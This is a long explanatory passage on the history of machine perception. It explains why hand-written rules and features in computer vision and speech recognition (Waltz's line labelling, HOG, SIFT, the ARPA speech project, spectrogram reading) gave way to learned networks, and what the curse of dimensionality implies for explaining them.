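# Why hand-written rules for perception failed, and what the curse of dimensionality says about explaining learned perception

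## Images and sounds as high-dimensional inputs

Machine perception is the part of computer science concerned with turning sensor readings, mainly photographs and sound recordings, into judgments about what they contain. Examples include software that reads handwritten amounts on bank cheques and the phone program that detects when its owner says a wake phrase. A perceptual verdict is the category or judgment that a person or a model gives to an image or a sound, such as "this is a husky" or "that was the word seven".

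For several decades, engineers wrote the criteria for classifying images and sounds by hand. Systems that learn their criteria from labelled examples have since taken over most of the field. A common explanation for the change is the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the cases, examples or parameters a method needs as the number of dimensions increases. According to this argument, an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can write rules over so many. Some people also conclude that nobody can explain a trained system's decisions in rules. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on what one means by a rule.

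### From a picture or a sound to a list of numbers

A digital grey image is a grid of small squares, called pixels, each with one brightness value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A 28 by 28 image, read row by row, is a list of 784 numbers. This is the format of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to train and compare recognition systems. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

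A sound recording is also a list of numbers, ordered in time. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a public dataset of 105,829 recordings in which 2,618 speakers say one of 35 short words, including 3,998 recordings of "seven". Each recording lasts at most a second and is measured 16,000 times per second (16 kHz), so a full clip is a list of 16,000 numbers. *Speech Recognition* (2018), a project that used a 65,000-clip version of the dataset, starts from those numbers but also converts clips into spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each pitch over time, and shrinks them to 28 by 28 grey pixels. The same second of speech can thus be 16,000 numbers or 784, depending on a choice an engineer made before recognition began.

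Mathematicians call an ordered list of numbers a vector and treat it as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 784 numbers fix a point in a space with 784 axes. The length of the list is the input dimension. We calculate the Euclidean distance between two points in this space as we would on paper, by subtracting the lists entry by entry, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For black and white images (0 or 1 at each pixel), the square of this distance is the number of pixels on which the two images differ.

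### A handwritten 7

A 7 drawn in pure black and white on the 28 by 28 grid might have a top bar 14 pixels long and 2 thick. Its stem starts under the right end of the bar and slants down to the left for 16 rows, with two black pixels side by side in each row. The bar has 28 black pixels and the stem has 32, so 60 of the 784 pixels are black.

Sliding the whole figure two pixels to the right changes 72 pixels, but any reader still calls it a 7. In each row of the stem, two black pixels turn white and two white ones turn black, which makes 64 changes, and the ends of the bar add 8 more. Erasing the bar instead changes only 28 of the 784 pixels, but leaves a slanted stroke that most readers would take for a 1. An entirely white image differs from the original 7 in 60 pixels, so by this count it is closer to the original than the shifted 7 is.

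Real characters behave the same way as this artificially neat drawing. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker shifted a 16 by 16 image of a handwritten digit sideways and found that its Euclidean distance from the original began to increase with the first pixel of movement. In *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) show a thick, slanted 9 that is closer to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9. Bengio and LeCun (2007) point out in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that a capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with a slightly shifted U.

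The reader's judgment, unlike the pixel count, is invariant, meaning it stays the same under changes such as shifting or relighting an object. The limits of this invariance are also part of what defines a category. A 6 tilted slightly is still a 6, but a 6 rotated by half a turn is a 9.

The category "7" is the set of all points whose 784 numbers form an image that a reader would call a 7. Sliding a digit sideways moves its point along a curve. With vertical shifts, rotation and changes of size as well, the curve becomes a four-dimensional surface. Simard and colleagues describe this surface for 16 by 16 images, where it sits inside a space of 256 dimensions. The number of quantities needed to describe the variation that actually occurs is called the intrinsic dimension. It is four for these transformations but well above four for real handwriting, because people also vary the thickness of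 the line, the style and the proportions of each stroke.

The surface also bends sharply. As a W slides across the frame, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times, once for each stroke that passes over it. Small steps along the surface can therefore point in different directions in pixel space, which is one reason a few stored examples are not enough to locate the rest of the category.

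### How many images, and how many categories

There are 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, count 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels. They put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>78</sup>. Nearly all of these possible images look like television static, and no camera will ever produce them.

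There are even more possible categories than possible images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>784</sup> possible categories for the small black-and-white images alone. A category picked at random would almost certainly have no description much shorter than an image-by-image list. Lin and colleagues calculate that, once the input has more than 260 binary values, a network for a typical yes-or-no function of this kind would take more bits to describe than there are atoms in the universe.

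People invented the category "7", draw it with a few movements of the hand, and learn it as children, so it is not a random category. Lin and colleagues argue that the categories people care about inherit regularities from the physical processes behind the data, and that these regularities permit far shorter descriptions than a random category would need. Bengio and LeCun express a similar hope, using the optic nerve as an analogy. If every way of connecting its millions of fibres to the brain were equally likely, the genome would not have room to encode the right one. But the right one keeps neighbouring fibres next to each other, which takes very little information to specify. The analogy does not prove that "7" or "husky" has a short description, but it shows why counting the possibilities cannot prove that they lack one.

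### Three ways of writing a category down

To state explicitly which images are 7s, someone can list the cases, store examples with a measure of similarity, or write a program that computes intermediate features. People tend to lump these methods together as "rules", but each faces a different obstacle.

A list of cases is a table with a row for every possible image and its label. Building it requires no insight into what a 7 is, but the problem is its size. Bengio and LeCun mention that the largest such table on a single memory chip in 2006 covered about 32 binary inputs, while the small digit image has 784.

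Storing examples shortens the table because one row can stand for many images. The simplest version, the nearest-neighbour method, compares a new image with every stored one and copies the label of the closest. Simard and colleagues explain that with plain Euclidean distance, the store must hold digits in almost every position, size, angle, thickness and writing style. Five settings for each of five such variations already make 3,125 images of a single person's 7, and every further independent variation multiplies the total. The alternative is a measure of similarity that ignores changes that don't affect the label, which someone has to specify.

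Stored examples can still work tolerably well on an easy task. Simard and colleagues stored 9,709 digits from US mail envelopes, all scaled to a common size, and tested the nearest-neighbour method on 2,007 others. Plain distance gave an error rate of 5.9%. A distance that allows for small shifts, rotations and similar distortions reduced this to 2.6%, about the same as the 2.5% error rate of two group members who labelled the test digits by eye. Both runs used the same stored examples, so the gain came from knowledge about handwriting that the researchers had put into the distance measure.

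A program can use intermediate features, which are quantities computed from the raw input, to reach a verdict without comparing whole images. For the 7, it might look for straight strokes, test whether one runs across the top and another descends from its right end, and confirm that the figure has no closed loop. Features can greatly reduce the computation required. Bengio and LeCun consider a small motif of 5 by 5 pixels that can appear at any of *D* places in an image of a million pixels. Matching whole-image templates takes a million operations for each place, while a detector that covers 25 pixels at a time takes 25. With two motifs that move independently, the templates have to cover every pair of places, which takes a million times *D*² operations, whereas two sets of small detectors take 50 times *D*.

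Parity, the question of whether an image has an even number of black pixels, clearly shows how the three approaches differ. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, a list of cases needs on the order of 2<sup>784</sup> entries. Comparing an image with its near neighbours is misleading, because changing any single pixel reverses the answer. But a program can compute parity in 784 steps by going through the pixels once and flipping a switch at each black one. A category can therefore have a one-line rule even when lists and stored examples both fail.

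The difficulty with programs is finding the right one. The program for parity is well known, but to recognise a "7" the designer must decide how straight the strokes have to be, how wide a gap in the ink may be, and how to handle writers who put a second bar through the stem. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) observe in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that a recogniser's accuracy depends largely on how good the designer's features are, and that the features must be designed afresh for each new problem. Engineers in vision and speech spent decades on this work. The curse of dimensionality applies to listing cases and to comparing inputs with stored examples. It implies that nobody will find a short program by enumeration, but it leaves open whether one exists.

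### Classifiers, training and neural networks

A classifier is any procedure that takes an input vector and returns a category, or a score for each category. All the methods above are classifiers, including the impossible table. Training adjusts a classifier's numerical settings, called parameters, to reduce its errors on a set of labelled examples. Researchers then estimate its accuracy on a separate test set, because it could do well on the training examples by memorising them.

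A neural network is a classifier that passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, such as replacing negative values with zero. Lin and colleagues write this as

$$f(x)=\sigma_n A_n \cdots \sigma_2 A_2\, \sigma_1 A_1 x,$$

where each *A* stands for the weighted sums of one layer (plus a constant offset for each sum) and each σ for its non-linear function. The weights and offsets are the parameters. A single layer that leads from 784 pixels to ten digit scores has 7,850 of them, and larger networks have millions or more, which is still nothing next to 10<sup>236</sup>. The numbers that come out of the middle layers are learned features: training on examples has set their content. In a hand-specified rule, by contrast, a person wrote the content down.

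A trained network is therefore a program with intermediate features, although no one wrote it line by line. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, compares networks to the programming language C, which can express any computable program but does not help programmers come up with the one they want. Theorems guarantee that even a network with one hidden layer between input and output can approximate any reasonable function if it is allowed to be absurdly large, but they do not explain how training finds a good network of practical size. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this objection to Lin and colleagues, arguing that saying the useful functions form a tiny class does not explain how a network finds the function that recognises dogs from pixels.

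### Reproducing, explaining and checking

Suppose a trained network returns "7" for the drawing described above, and someone asks for the rule behind that answer. The request could mean at least three things.

Reproducing the classifier means writing rules that give the same label as the network on every input, or on a stated share of inputs. Explaining one label is a smaller job, because it only requires identifying what about a particular drawing led to "7". Checking the explanation means testing whether it matches what the network computes, a property researchers call faithfulness.

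Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee the others. A copy of the network's parameters reproduces it perfectly, but a reader learns almost nothing from them. The statement "there is a bar across the top and a stem slanting down from its right end" may correctly explain the network's answer for this drawing but reproduce the network poorly, since the network may also accept 7s with a curved top or a second bar. The statement may also sound right but be false, because the network could be responding to the empty area at the lower right, which many 7s also have.

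Checking an explanation often takes less work than people expect, because it doesn't require an account of the whole classifier. One test is to erase the bar and run the network again. If the answer is still "7", the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If the answer becomes "1", the explanation has passed one test, and the next might be to leave the bar alone and fill in the lower right corner. Each test takes one run of the network. No one can run all 10<sup>236</sup> images, so a claim that the bar matters in every 7 has to rest on either a sample of images or an analysis of the network's internal steps. A claim about this one drawing and its near variants needs much less evidence, provided that whoever makes it says which variants it covers.

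## Hand-written rules and features in computer vision

The earliest programs for interpreting pictures involved no training. People wrote every step by hand, from finding the lines in an image to naming the solids those lines outlined. Over the next fifty years, they replaced the hand-written steps with learned ones, roughly from last to first. They started with the final decision, then moved to the templates for parts of an object, and then to the description of small patches of pixels.

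### Line drawings of toy blocks

In the early 1960s Lawrence Roberts, at MIT, wrote a program that extracted lines from photographs of blocks and matched them to stored models of a few simple solids. Later in the decade, Adolfo Guzman worked without stored models. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 7*, he bought a large set of toy blocks, took many pictures of them and noticed how often two kinds of junction appeared. These were the fork, where three lines meet like the letter Y, and the arrow, where three lines form two barbs and a shaft. Guzman treated each junction as evidence about which faces belong to the same block. A fork links all three faces around it, and an arrow links the two faces on either side of its shaft.

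These rules of thumb had exceptions. David Huffman and Max Clowes independently looked for the geometry behind the rules, and Waltz (1972), in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*, extended their scheme into the most complete rule system of the period. In his basic scheme, every line in a drawing represents a convex edge, a concave edge, an obscuring edge (where a surface hides whatever is behind it), a crack between two touching blocks, or the border of a shadow. Obscuring edges and shadow borders also have a direction, which shows which side is in front or in the dark, so there are seven possible labels for a line.

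Two lines that meet in an L could therefore carry 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of labels. Waltz worked out that real corners and shadows can produce only nine of them. For instance, if one arm of the L is a shadow border, the other must be too. He did the same for forks, arrows and several other junctions, and stored the results as a dictionary.

The program starts by giving each junction its full list of dictionary entries. It then compares neighbouring junctions, because a line must have the same label at both ends. Suppose the entries at one end allow a line to be convex or a shadow border, while those at the other end allow convex or concave. Only convex is possible, so the program deletes every entry at either end that gives the line a different label. A deletion can leave an entry at the next junction without a match, so the program deletes that entry too. It repeats the comparisons until nothing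 changes.

Waltz meant this only as a filter, to shorten the lists before a search through complete labellings. A cube seen from one corner has nine visible lines, so even the seven basic labels give 7<sup>9</sup>, or about 40 million, conceivable labellings. His full set of labels also recorded the lighting on both sides of each edge, which made it easier to rule out wrong combinations but gave a fork almost 3,000 legal entries. He wrote the filter because these lists were so long. To his amazement, the filter alone left one label per line in the first few scenes he tried. The running time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

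Waltz's system could cope with exponential growth because its dictionary lists only junctions of a few lines each, and the constraints between neighbouring junctions narrow down the possible interpretations. The problem was its assumptions about the input. Waltz assumed that the objects have flat faces, that they stand on a horizontal table that fills the background, and that a person or another program has already supplied "a reasonably good line drawing".

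Photographs violate all of these assumptions, and violating the last is probably the most damaging. If two faces of a cube are equally bright, the edge between them disappears. The fork at the near corner loses a line and turns into an L, and so does the arrow at the other end of the missing edge. The program then looks up both junctions in the wrong part of the dictionary, and may find no consistent labelling, or find one that describes a different solid. Waltz added ways of handling some missing lines. But photographs also contain lines that should not be there, such as a printed stripe, the grain of a table, or the hundreds of lines that a husky's fur would produce. None of his five kinds of edge covers a mark on a surface.

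Waltz expected "considerable obstacles" in extending the work to general scenes. He thought cylinders and cones would be manageable, and he hoped to approximate furniture and tools with simpler outer shapes once someone had worked out how to reconstruct their hidden sides. Getting good outlines from photographs took much longer than he might have hoped. In *The Dark Ages*, a slide history of object recognition before deep learning, Zitnick writes that researchers could "finally" detect object boundaries reliably in 2005.

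### Models and expert systems

Some groups tried to make up for poor line detection by giving their programs more knowledge about objects. Around 1980, Rodney Brooks at Stanford built ACRONYM, which used three-dimensional models of aircraft. Each model combined swept shapes, such as cylinders, with inequalities that limited their sizes and angles. The program used a model to predict the strips and ellipses that an aeroplane should produce in an aerial photograph, then searched the image for a set of shapes that satisfied the inequalities.

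Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman at the University of Massachusetts built VISIONS, a system that divided colour photographs of houses and roads into regions and used hand-written knowledge to interpret them. For the project's later Schema System, programmers wrote a separate procedure for each kind of object. A procedure for grass might look for green, finely textured regions low in the frame, and one for a roof might start a search for walls underneath.

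This approach could use context that Waltz's dictionary lacked, but people had to write and adjust the knowledge for each new kind of object. The results also still depended on whether the first stage had divided the image into sensible regions. A rule that labels green regions as grass can mislabel green paint and miss dry grass. A programmer can add an exception for each case, but only after thinking of it.

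### Histograms of oriented gradients

The detector in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) moves a window of 64 by 128 pixels across a photograph and decides, at each position, whether the window contains an upright person. It does not use named lines and regions. People designed its features, known as HOG, and a learning algorithm fitted the final decision rule.

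The first step measures how brightness changes around each pixel. The program subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's. If the two differences are 40 and 30, the gradient has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and an angle of about 37 degrees.

Next, the program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, with 8 cells across and 16 down. Each cell gets a histogram with nine bins of 20 degrees each, covering the angles from 0 to 180 degrees. Opposite directions count as the same, so a dark coat against snow gives the same result as a white coat against a dark hedge. Every pixel splits its gradient strength between the two nearest bins. The pixel in the example adds about 33 to the bin centred on 30 degrees and about 17 to the one centred on 50.

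The histogram keeps the direction of an edge but discards most of the information about its exact position. A vertical edge that moves two pixels sideways stays in the same cell for six of its eight possible starting positions. The same shift changed 72 pixels in the drawing of a 7.

The third step deals with lighting. The program groups the cells into blocks of two by two, which gives 4 × 9 = 36 numbers per block, and divides these by their overall length:

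$$v' = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here *v* is the list of 36 numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero in blank areas. If stronger light doubles all the brightness differences, the numbers in *v* and its length as a vector both double, so the result hardly changes. The blocks overlap because each starts one cell after the last. A window contains 7 × 15 = 105 blocks, which give 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

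Finally, a linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training on windows with and without people sets the weights. For example, near-vertical edges where the legs usually are might get a positive weight.

Dalal and Triggs arrived at this design partly by experiment. They varied each stage, measured the effect on accuracy and found that fine angle bins, fairly coarse cells and careful local normalisation all mattered. The features separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing MIT collection of pedestrians, so the two researchers assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people. The method's weakness is its single rigid template, because a cyclist or a seated person has edges in quite different cells from a pedestrian.

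### Interest points and movable parts

SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, uses similar histograms but computes them only at selected places. The program blurs the image by different amounts and finds light or dark blobs that stand out at some level of blur. The size of the blob sets the size of the patch, and the main gradient direction inside the patch sets its orientation. The program divides the patch into 16 cells and makes a histogram of eight gradient directions for each, which gives 128 numbers. Enlarging or turning the photograph changes the patch in the same way, so the 128 numbers remain nearly the same.

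For objects that bend, Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed the deformable parts model, which has a coarse HOG template for the whole object and finer ones for its parts. The idea of parts connected by springs dates back to 1973. In the version that Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, describe, the score for a possible person is

$$s=\sum_i \max_{x,y}\left[\hat s_i(x,y)-\left(a_i\Delta x+b_i\Delta y+c_i\Delta x^2+d_i\Delta y^2\right)\right].$$

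For each part *i*, ŝ<sub>i</sub> measures how well its template matches the image at position (*x*, *y*), and Δx and Δy give the distance from the part's usual place. The terms in round brackets penalize stretching the spring. The program picks the best position for every part and adds up the results. It learns both the templates and the springs from training images, and nobody has to mark the parts in them. By this stage, people designed little by hand besides the gradient histograms and the general arrangement of the model.

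### Replacing the stages of a person detector with people

When a detector of this kind misses someone, any of its stages could be at fault. Parikh and Zitnick looked for the weak stage by having people do the work of one or more stages while the program did the rest. They used 50 photographs from INRIA, the collection that Dalal and Triggs had assembled, and 100 from PASCAL, a harder collection with more varied poses and more partly hidden people. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a detector finds everyone with no false alarms. The program alone scored 0.7146 on INRIA and 0.4625 on PASCAL.

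To replace the part detector, the researchers cut the photographs into small overlapping patches and showed them in random order to online workers, who said whether each patch contained a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another part of a person or none of these. Ten people judged each patch. The program then combined their answers as if its own part detector had produced them, which raised average precision on PASCAL by as much as 0.24.

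In other runs, people handled the last stage, which removes duplicate detections and can take account of the rest of the scene. This improved the score by up to 0.15 on PASCAL. Having people judge whether a spatial arrangement of parts looked like a person brought no consistent gain, so the springs were already about as good as they needed to be. The main weakness was in recognising what a small patch showed.

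Part detection combines hand-designed HOG features with learned templates, so this result alone does not show that the features are at fault. Another comparison gives more direct evidence that they are. People detected persons about as well in grey or low-resolution images as in the originals, but did significantly worse when shown only normalised gradients, especially on PASCAL. The gradients seem to leave out information that people use, though the participants may instead have been unused to such images.

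Parikh and Zitnick, in *Human-Debugging of Machines*, summarise an earlier experiment that compared the effects of features, learning algorithms and the amount of training data. To stop people from using their knowledge of the world, they turned each image's feature numbers into an abstract pattern and asked people to learn the categories from these patterns. People did no better than standard learning algorithms, and the choice of features affected accuracy more than the other two factors. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because their accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were drawn. On one task, people were 34% accurate when the numbers were drawn as coloured bars and 50% accurate when the same numbers were drawn as a heat map.

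The person-detector study is small and reports several other limitations. Distracted workers make mistakes, so the gains may be underestimates. Workers looked for parts with names, whereas a program can use parts without names. People who looked at whole colour or grey photographs beat every combination of person and program, so human vision may not work through these stages.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

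A large public test of hand-designed features against learned ones came a year later. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains the scoring. Each photograph has one official label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, so a program could give five answers per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five answers was the official label.

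The best entry with hand-designed features came from a team called ISI. It used Fisher vectors, which summarise how the local descriptors in an image differ from a typical collection of them, and passed the results to linear classifiers. The winning entry was a neural network with 60 million parameters that took the pixels' red, green and blue values as input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a top-5 error of 15.3% for the network and 26.2% for ISI's entry, the runner-up. The winning entry was also trained on some extra ImageNet photographs, but without them the error was 16.4%, still almost ten points lower than ISI's.

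The 2010 winner of the ImageNet competition, which relied on SIFT and another hand-designed feature, had an error of 28.2%. Two more years of work on such features lowered the error by about two percentage points.

Jitendra Malik, who had worked on hand-designed vision systems, recalls in Communications of the ACM that most of the field had not expected neural networks to compete. At the workshop where Krizhevsky and colleagues presented their result, people were impressed but wondered whether it would carry over to other tasks or whether other groups could reproduce it. Within a year or two, he writes, both doubts were gone, and a modified version of the network also led on PASCAL object detection. Malik gives much of the credit to large datasets and fast graphics processors, though how to divide that credit is still disputed.

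People still chose the number of layers and the size of the filters by hand, and they required each filter to be the same at every position in the image. But they no longer specified which patterns the filters should respond to.

The winning entry's error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error rate of about 5% for a trained person on the same task.

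### Matching points between photographs

SIFT is still used for a different kind of problem, building three-dimensional models from photographs. To model a church from tourists' pictures, a program first has to find points in different pictures that show the same bit of stone. It can then calculate where the cameras stood and how far away each point is. *Feature-Optimized Vision for Adaptive 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) describes local features as still a foundation of this work, although learned features and matchers have raised the best achievable quality.

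Hand-designed features remained competitive in 3D reconstruction and camera localization for years after 2012. Csurka, Humenberger and Dance noted in a survey that learned features scored highest at matching image patches, but that SIFT did as well or better in complete systems for these tasks. Higher scores on isolated patches evidently did not guarantee a better reconstruction.

*PySIFT* (Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for SIFT. On four benchmarks, it compared SIFT, with descriptors pooled over several patch sizes, against versions that used the network HardNet to compute the descriptor or the network OriNet to set the orientation. The hand-designed version was more accurate on every measure and ran 2 to 18 times faster. The paper also introduces the group's own SIFT software, and HardNet dates from 2017, so the result does not show that SIFT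 beats the best learned features of 2026. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend combining SIFT with a learned matcher, a network that considers the points in both photographs together before pairing them.

Learned methods do better under harsher conditions. *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025), a survey, lists repetitive patterns and extreme changes in appearance among the cases where hand-designed features can fail. *Rig-Aware 3D Reconstruction of Vehicle Undercarriages using Gaussian Splatting* (2026) uses learned features and matchers for photographs of the undersides of vehicles because they work better with extreme viewpoints and lighting and on surfaces with little texture. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) documents learned replacements for many stages of the process, including the choice of which photographs to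 compare.

Hand-written features suit matching because much of the required invariance can be described by a formula. When a camera turns or moves closer, the image of a small flat patch rotates or grows in a way that geometry predicts, so Lowe could build a correction for this into SIFT. A program can also use a few matches to estimate how the camera moved between two pictures and then discard any other matches that don't fit the estimate, so the features can be wrong fairly often without spoiling the result.

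No geometric formula maps an image of one husky to an image of another, and camera positions can't be used to detect a husky mislabelled as a wolf. According to Zitnick's history, SIFT had the same limit. It worked well when two images showed the same thing, as in recognising a particular CD cover or stitching photographs into panoramas, but interest points of this kind did not work for recognising categories.

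## Hand-written rules in speech recognition

Speech researchers had a physical theory of how speech sounds are produced, whereas researchers who wanted to recognise huskies had no such theory for their categories. The throat and mouth form a tube that amplifies some frequencies more than others, and moving the tongue or lips changes which ones. By 1960 the Swedish engineer Gunnar Fant had worked out many of the relations between the tube's shape and the frequencies it amplifies. It therefore seemed reasonable to expect that experts could write rules for recognising phonemes, the vowels and consonants that distinguish one word from another.

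### What a spectrogram shows

The rules were meant to work on spectrograms, which plot time horizontally and frequency vertically, with darker areas where there is more energy. To draw one, a program takes a slice of sound lasting a few thousandths of a second, measures the energy at each frequency, moves forward slightly and repeats. Vowels appear as dark bands, called formants, at the frequencies the vocal tract amplifies. An /s/ looks like a patch of noise near the top.

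On a spectrogram, the stop consonants /b/, /d/, /g/, /p/, /t/ and /k/ leave a pale gap while the speaker blocks the airflow, then a short burst when the air escapes. They differ in voicing and in where the speaker blocks the air, which is at the lips for /b/ and /p/ (labial), the ridge behind the teeth for /d/ and /t/ (alveolar), and the back of the mouth for /g/ and /k/ (velar). /b/, /d/ and /g/ are voiced, and the other three are not. The main clue to voicing is usually the delay between the burst and when the vocal cords start vibrating. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988) shows a /g/ with a delay of about 20 milliseconds and a /k/ with one of about 60.

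A speech sound changes with the sounds around it. In *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning*, the MIT speech scientist Victor Zue compares the /t/ in "two" with the /t/ in "ten". The burst in "two" is lower in frequency because the speaker's lips are already rounding for the vowel. A rule for /t/ therefore has to account for the next sound, which the program also has to identify.

### The US speech understanding project, 1971 to 1976

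In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year project on understanding connected speech. A study group led by Allen Newell set the targets. A system should handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, spoken by many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could be limited to an artificial grammar and a narrow subject, and could adjust slightly to each speaker.

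Some researchers, including Newell's group, doubted that the sound alone contained enough information to identify the words. The systems therefore combined phonetic rules with knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. In Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, separate programs for syllables, words and phrases wrote their guesses into a shared store called a blackboard. A guess about a phrase could prompt a search for a particular word, and a likely word could support a guess about a phrase. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), built at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, produced alternative phoneme labels and searched them for words that formed a grammatical question about travel budgets.

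Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, worked out the permitted combinations in advance. A program merged the grammar, word pronunciations and rules for how words run together into a single network of about 15,000 states. Each path through the network was a sentence the system could accept. During recognition, Harpy compared short segments of sound with 98 stored spectra and kept only the most promising paths at each step.

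Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the project reports that Harpy understood 95% of test sentences from five speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Hearsay-II understood between 74% and 91%, depending on the grammar, and HWIM understood 44%. HWIM's task was harder than Harpy's, because its grammar allowed an average of 196 possible words at each point in a sentence, by Klatt's measure, compared with 33 for Harpy.

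Even so, Harpy's design had clear advantages. It could keep several interpretations open until later sounds favoured one, and it never spent time on word sequences that the grammar ruled out. People had written the pronunciations and grammar, but Harpy adjusted its stored spectra to each speaker using about 20 training sentences, so the project's most successful system was already partly fitted to recordings. *Speech Recognition Expert System* (Komori, 1992) says the project showed that knowledge of language helps recognition, but also that the systems needed more accurate models of sounds.

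### Victor Zue's spectrogram readings

If a person could identify phonemes from a spectrogram, the information had to be in the picture, and perhaps the person could explain how to find it. Early attempts were discouraging. In 1973 Klatt and Kenneth Stevens correctly labelled only about a third of the segments in 19 sentences, though they had made the task harder by viewing the spectrogram through a sliding window that showed 0.3 seconds at a time.

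Zue had spent more than 2,000 hours practising. Ronald Cole, Zue and colleagues tested his ability in the late 1970s, in work summarised by Lamel. Zue labelled 23 sentences spoken by two men, giving up to three labels for each segment. In 85% of cases, at least one of his labels matched the transcription of at least one of three phoneticians. His first choice matched 67% of the time. The phoneticians also agreed with one another 85% of the time, but they did not have three guesses, so the equal figures don't show that he was as accurate as they were. He still did better than the automatic phoneme recognisers of the time.

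Zue argued in *Acoustic-Phonetic Knowledge Representation* (1982) that phonetic rules, properly applied, could extract a great deal of information from speech and so substantially improve recognition systems. Groups in Britain, France and the United States began building programs that imitated spectrogram readers.

Lamel illustrates the reasoning with a spectrogram that starts with a burst and a delay of about 90 milliseconds before voicing, which suggests /p/, /t/ or /k/. The burst's energy is concentrated at about 1,600 hertz and at almost three times that frequency, a pattern typical of a blockage at the back of the mouth, so the first sound is a /k/. She works through the remaining sounds in the same way, keeping two or three candidates where the evidence is mixed. "Consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that matches the remaining possibilities.

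### Five readers and 299 talkers

Earlier studies had mostly tested one reader on a few voices. For her doctoral thesis at MIT, Lamel tested five readers, all of whom had taught spectrogram reading, on 615 stop consonants spoken by 299 people. To keep the readers from guessing words, she showed them only the stop, any neighboring consonant that was part of the test, and the vowel on each side. She also played extracts like these to people without phonetic training.

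On average, the readers' first choice was correct 73% to 82% of the time, depending on where the stop occurred, or 77% to 93% if a correct second choice also counted. The listeners scored 85% to 97%, but their tests included many more recordings, and Lamel had deliberately given the readers extra examples that some listeners had misheard. It is fairer to compare the readers' scores with the listeners' scores on the same recordings.

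| Position of the stop | Readers, first choice | Listeners, same recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at the start of a syllable | 78% | 91% |
| At the start of a syllable, after /s/ or /z/ | 82% | 82% |
| At the start of a syllable, before /l/, /r/ or /w/ (with "ch" and "j" sounds included) | 73% | 86% |
| Alone, later in a syllable | 73% | 83% |
| After a nasal such as /n/, later in a syllable | 78% | 90% |

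The tie in the second row is partly due to generous scoring. One reader gave two equally likely answers for more than half of the examples, and Lamel counted these as correct if either answer was right. Crediting only half of these double answers would lower that reader's score by about 15 percentage points. Two of the other rows are each based on a single reader.

The readers made roughly as many errors in place as in voicing, but they trailed listeners most on place. Readers identified it about 90% of the time, and listeners at least 98%. Spectrograms may hide details that the ear picks up. When Lamel tried a display based on a model of human hearing, the formant movements were clearer in two examples that readers had misread.

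### Lamel's rule system

Lamel then tried to write down what the readers knew. Her program first decided on voicing and place, and then looked up the stop with that combination. It contained rules such as these, given here in slightly simplified wording:

- If the delay before voicing is long, there is strong evidence that the stop is voiceless.
- If the burst is mostly at high frequencies, there is strong evidence that the stop is alveolar.
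- If the burst is mostly at high frequencies and the vowel is a front vowel, as in "see", there is also strong evidence for velar and weak evidence for labial.

The third rule is needed because a /k/ before a front vowel can have almost the same burst as a /t/. The program added up the evidence for each possibility instead of stopping at the first rule that applied. It counted strong evidence as 0.8, medium as 0.5 and weak as 0.2, with a minus sign for evidence against. The scores for a /p/ between two front vowels changed as follows.

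| Observation | Evidence added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 31 milliseconds, neither short nor long; no voicing during the gap | Voiceless +0.5 | Voiceless 0.5 |
| Breath noise after the burst | Voiceless +0.8 | Voiceless 1.3 |
| Burst spread across all frequencies | Labial +0.8 | Labial 0.8 |
| Burst weaker than the vowel | Labial +0.5 | Labial 1.3 |
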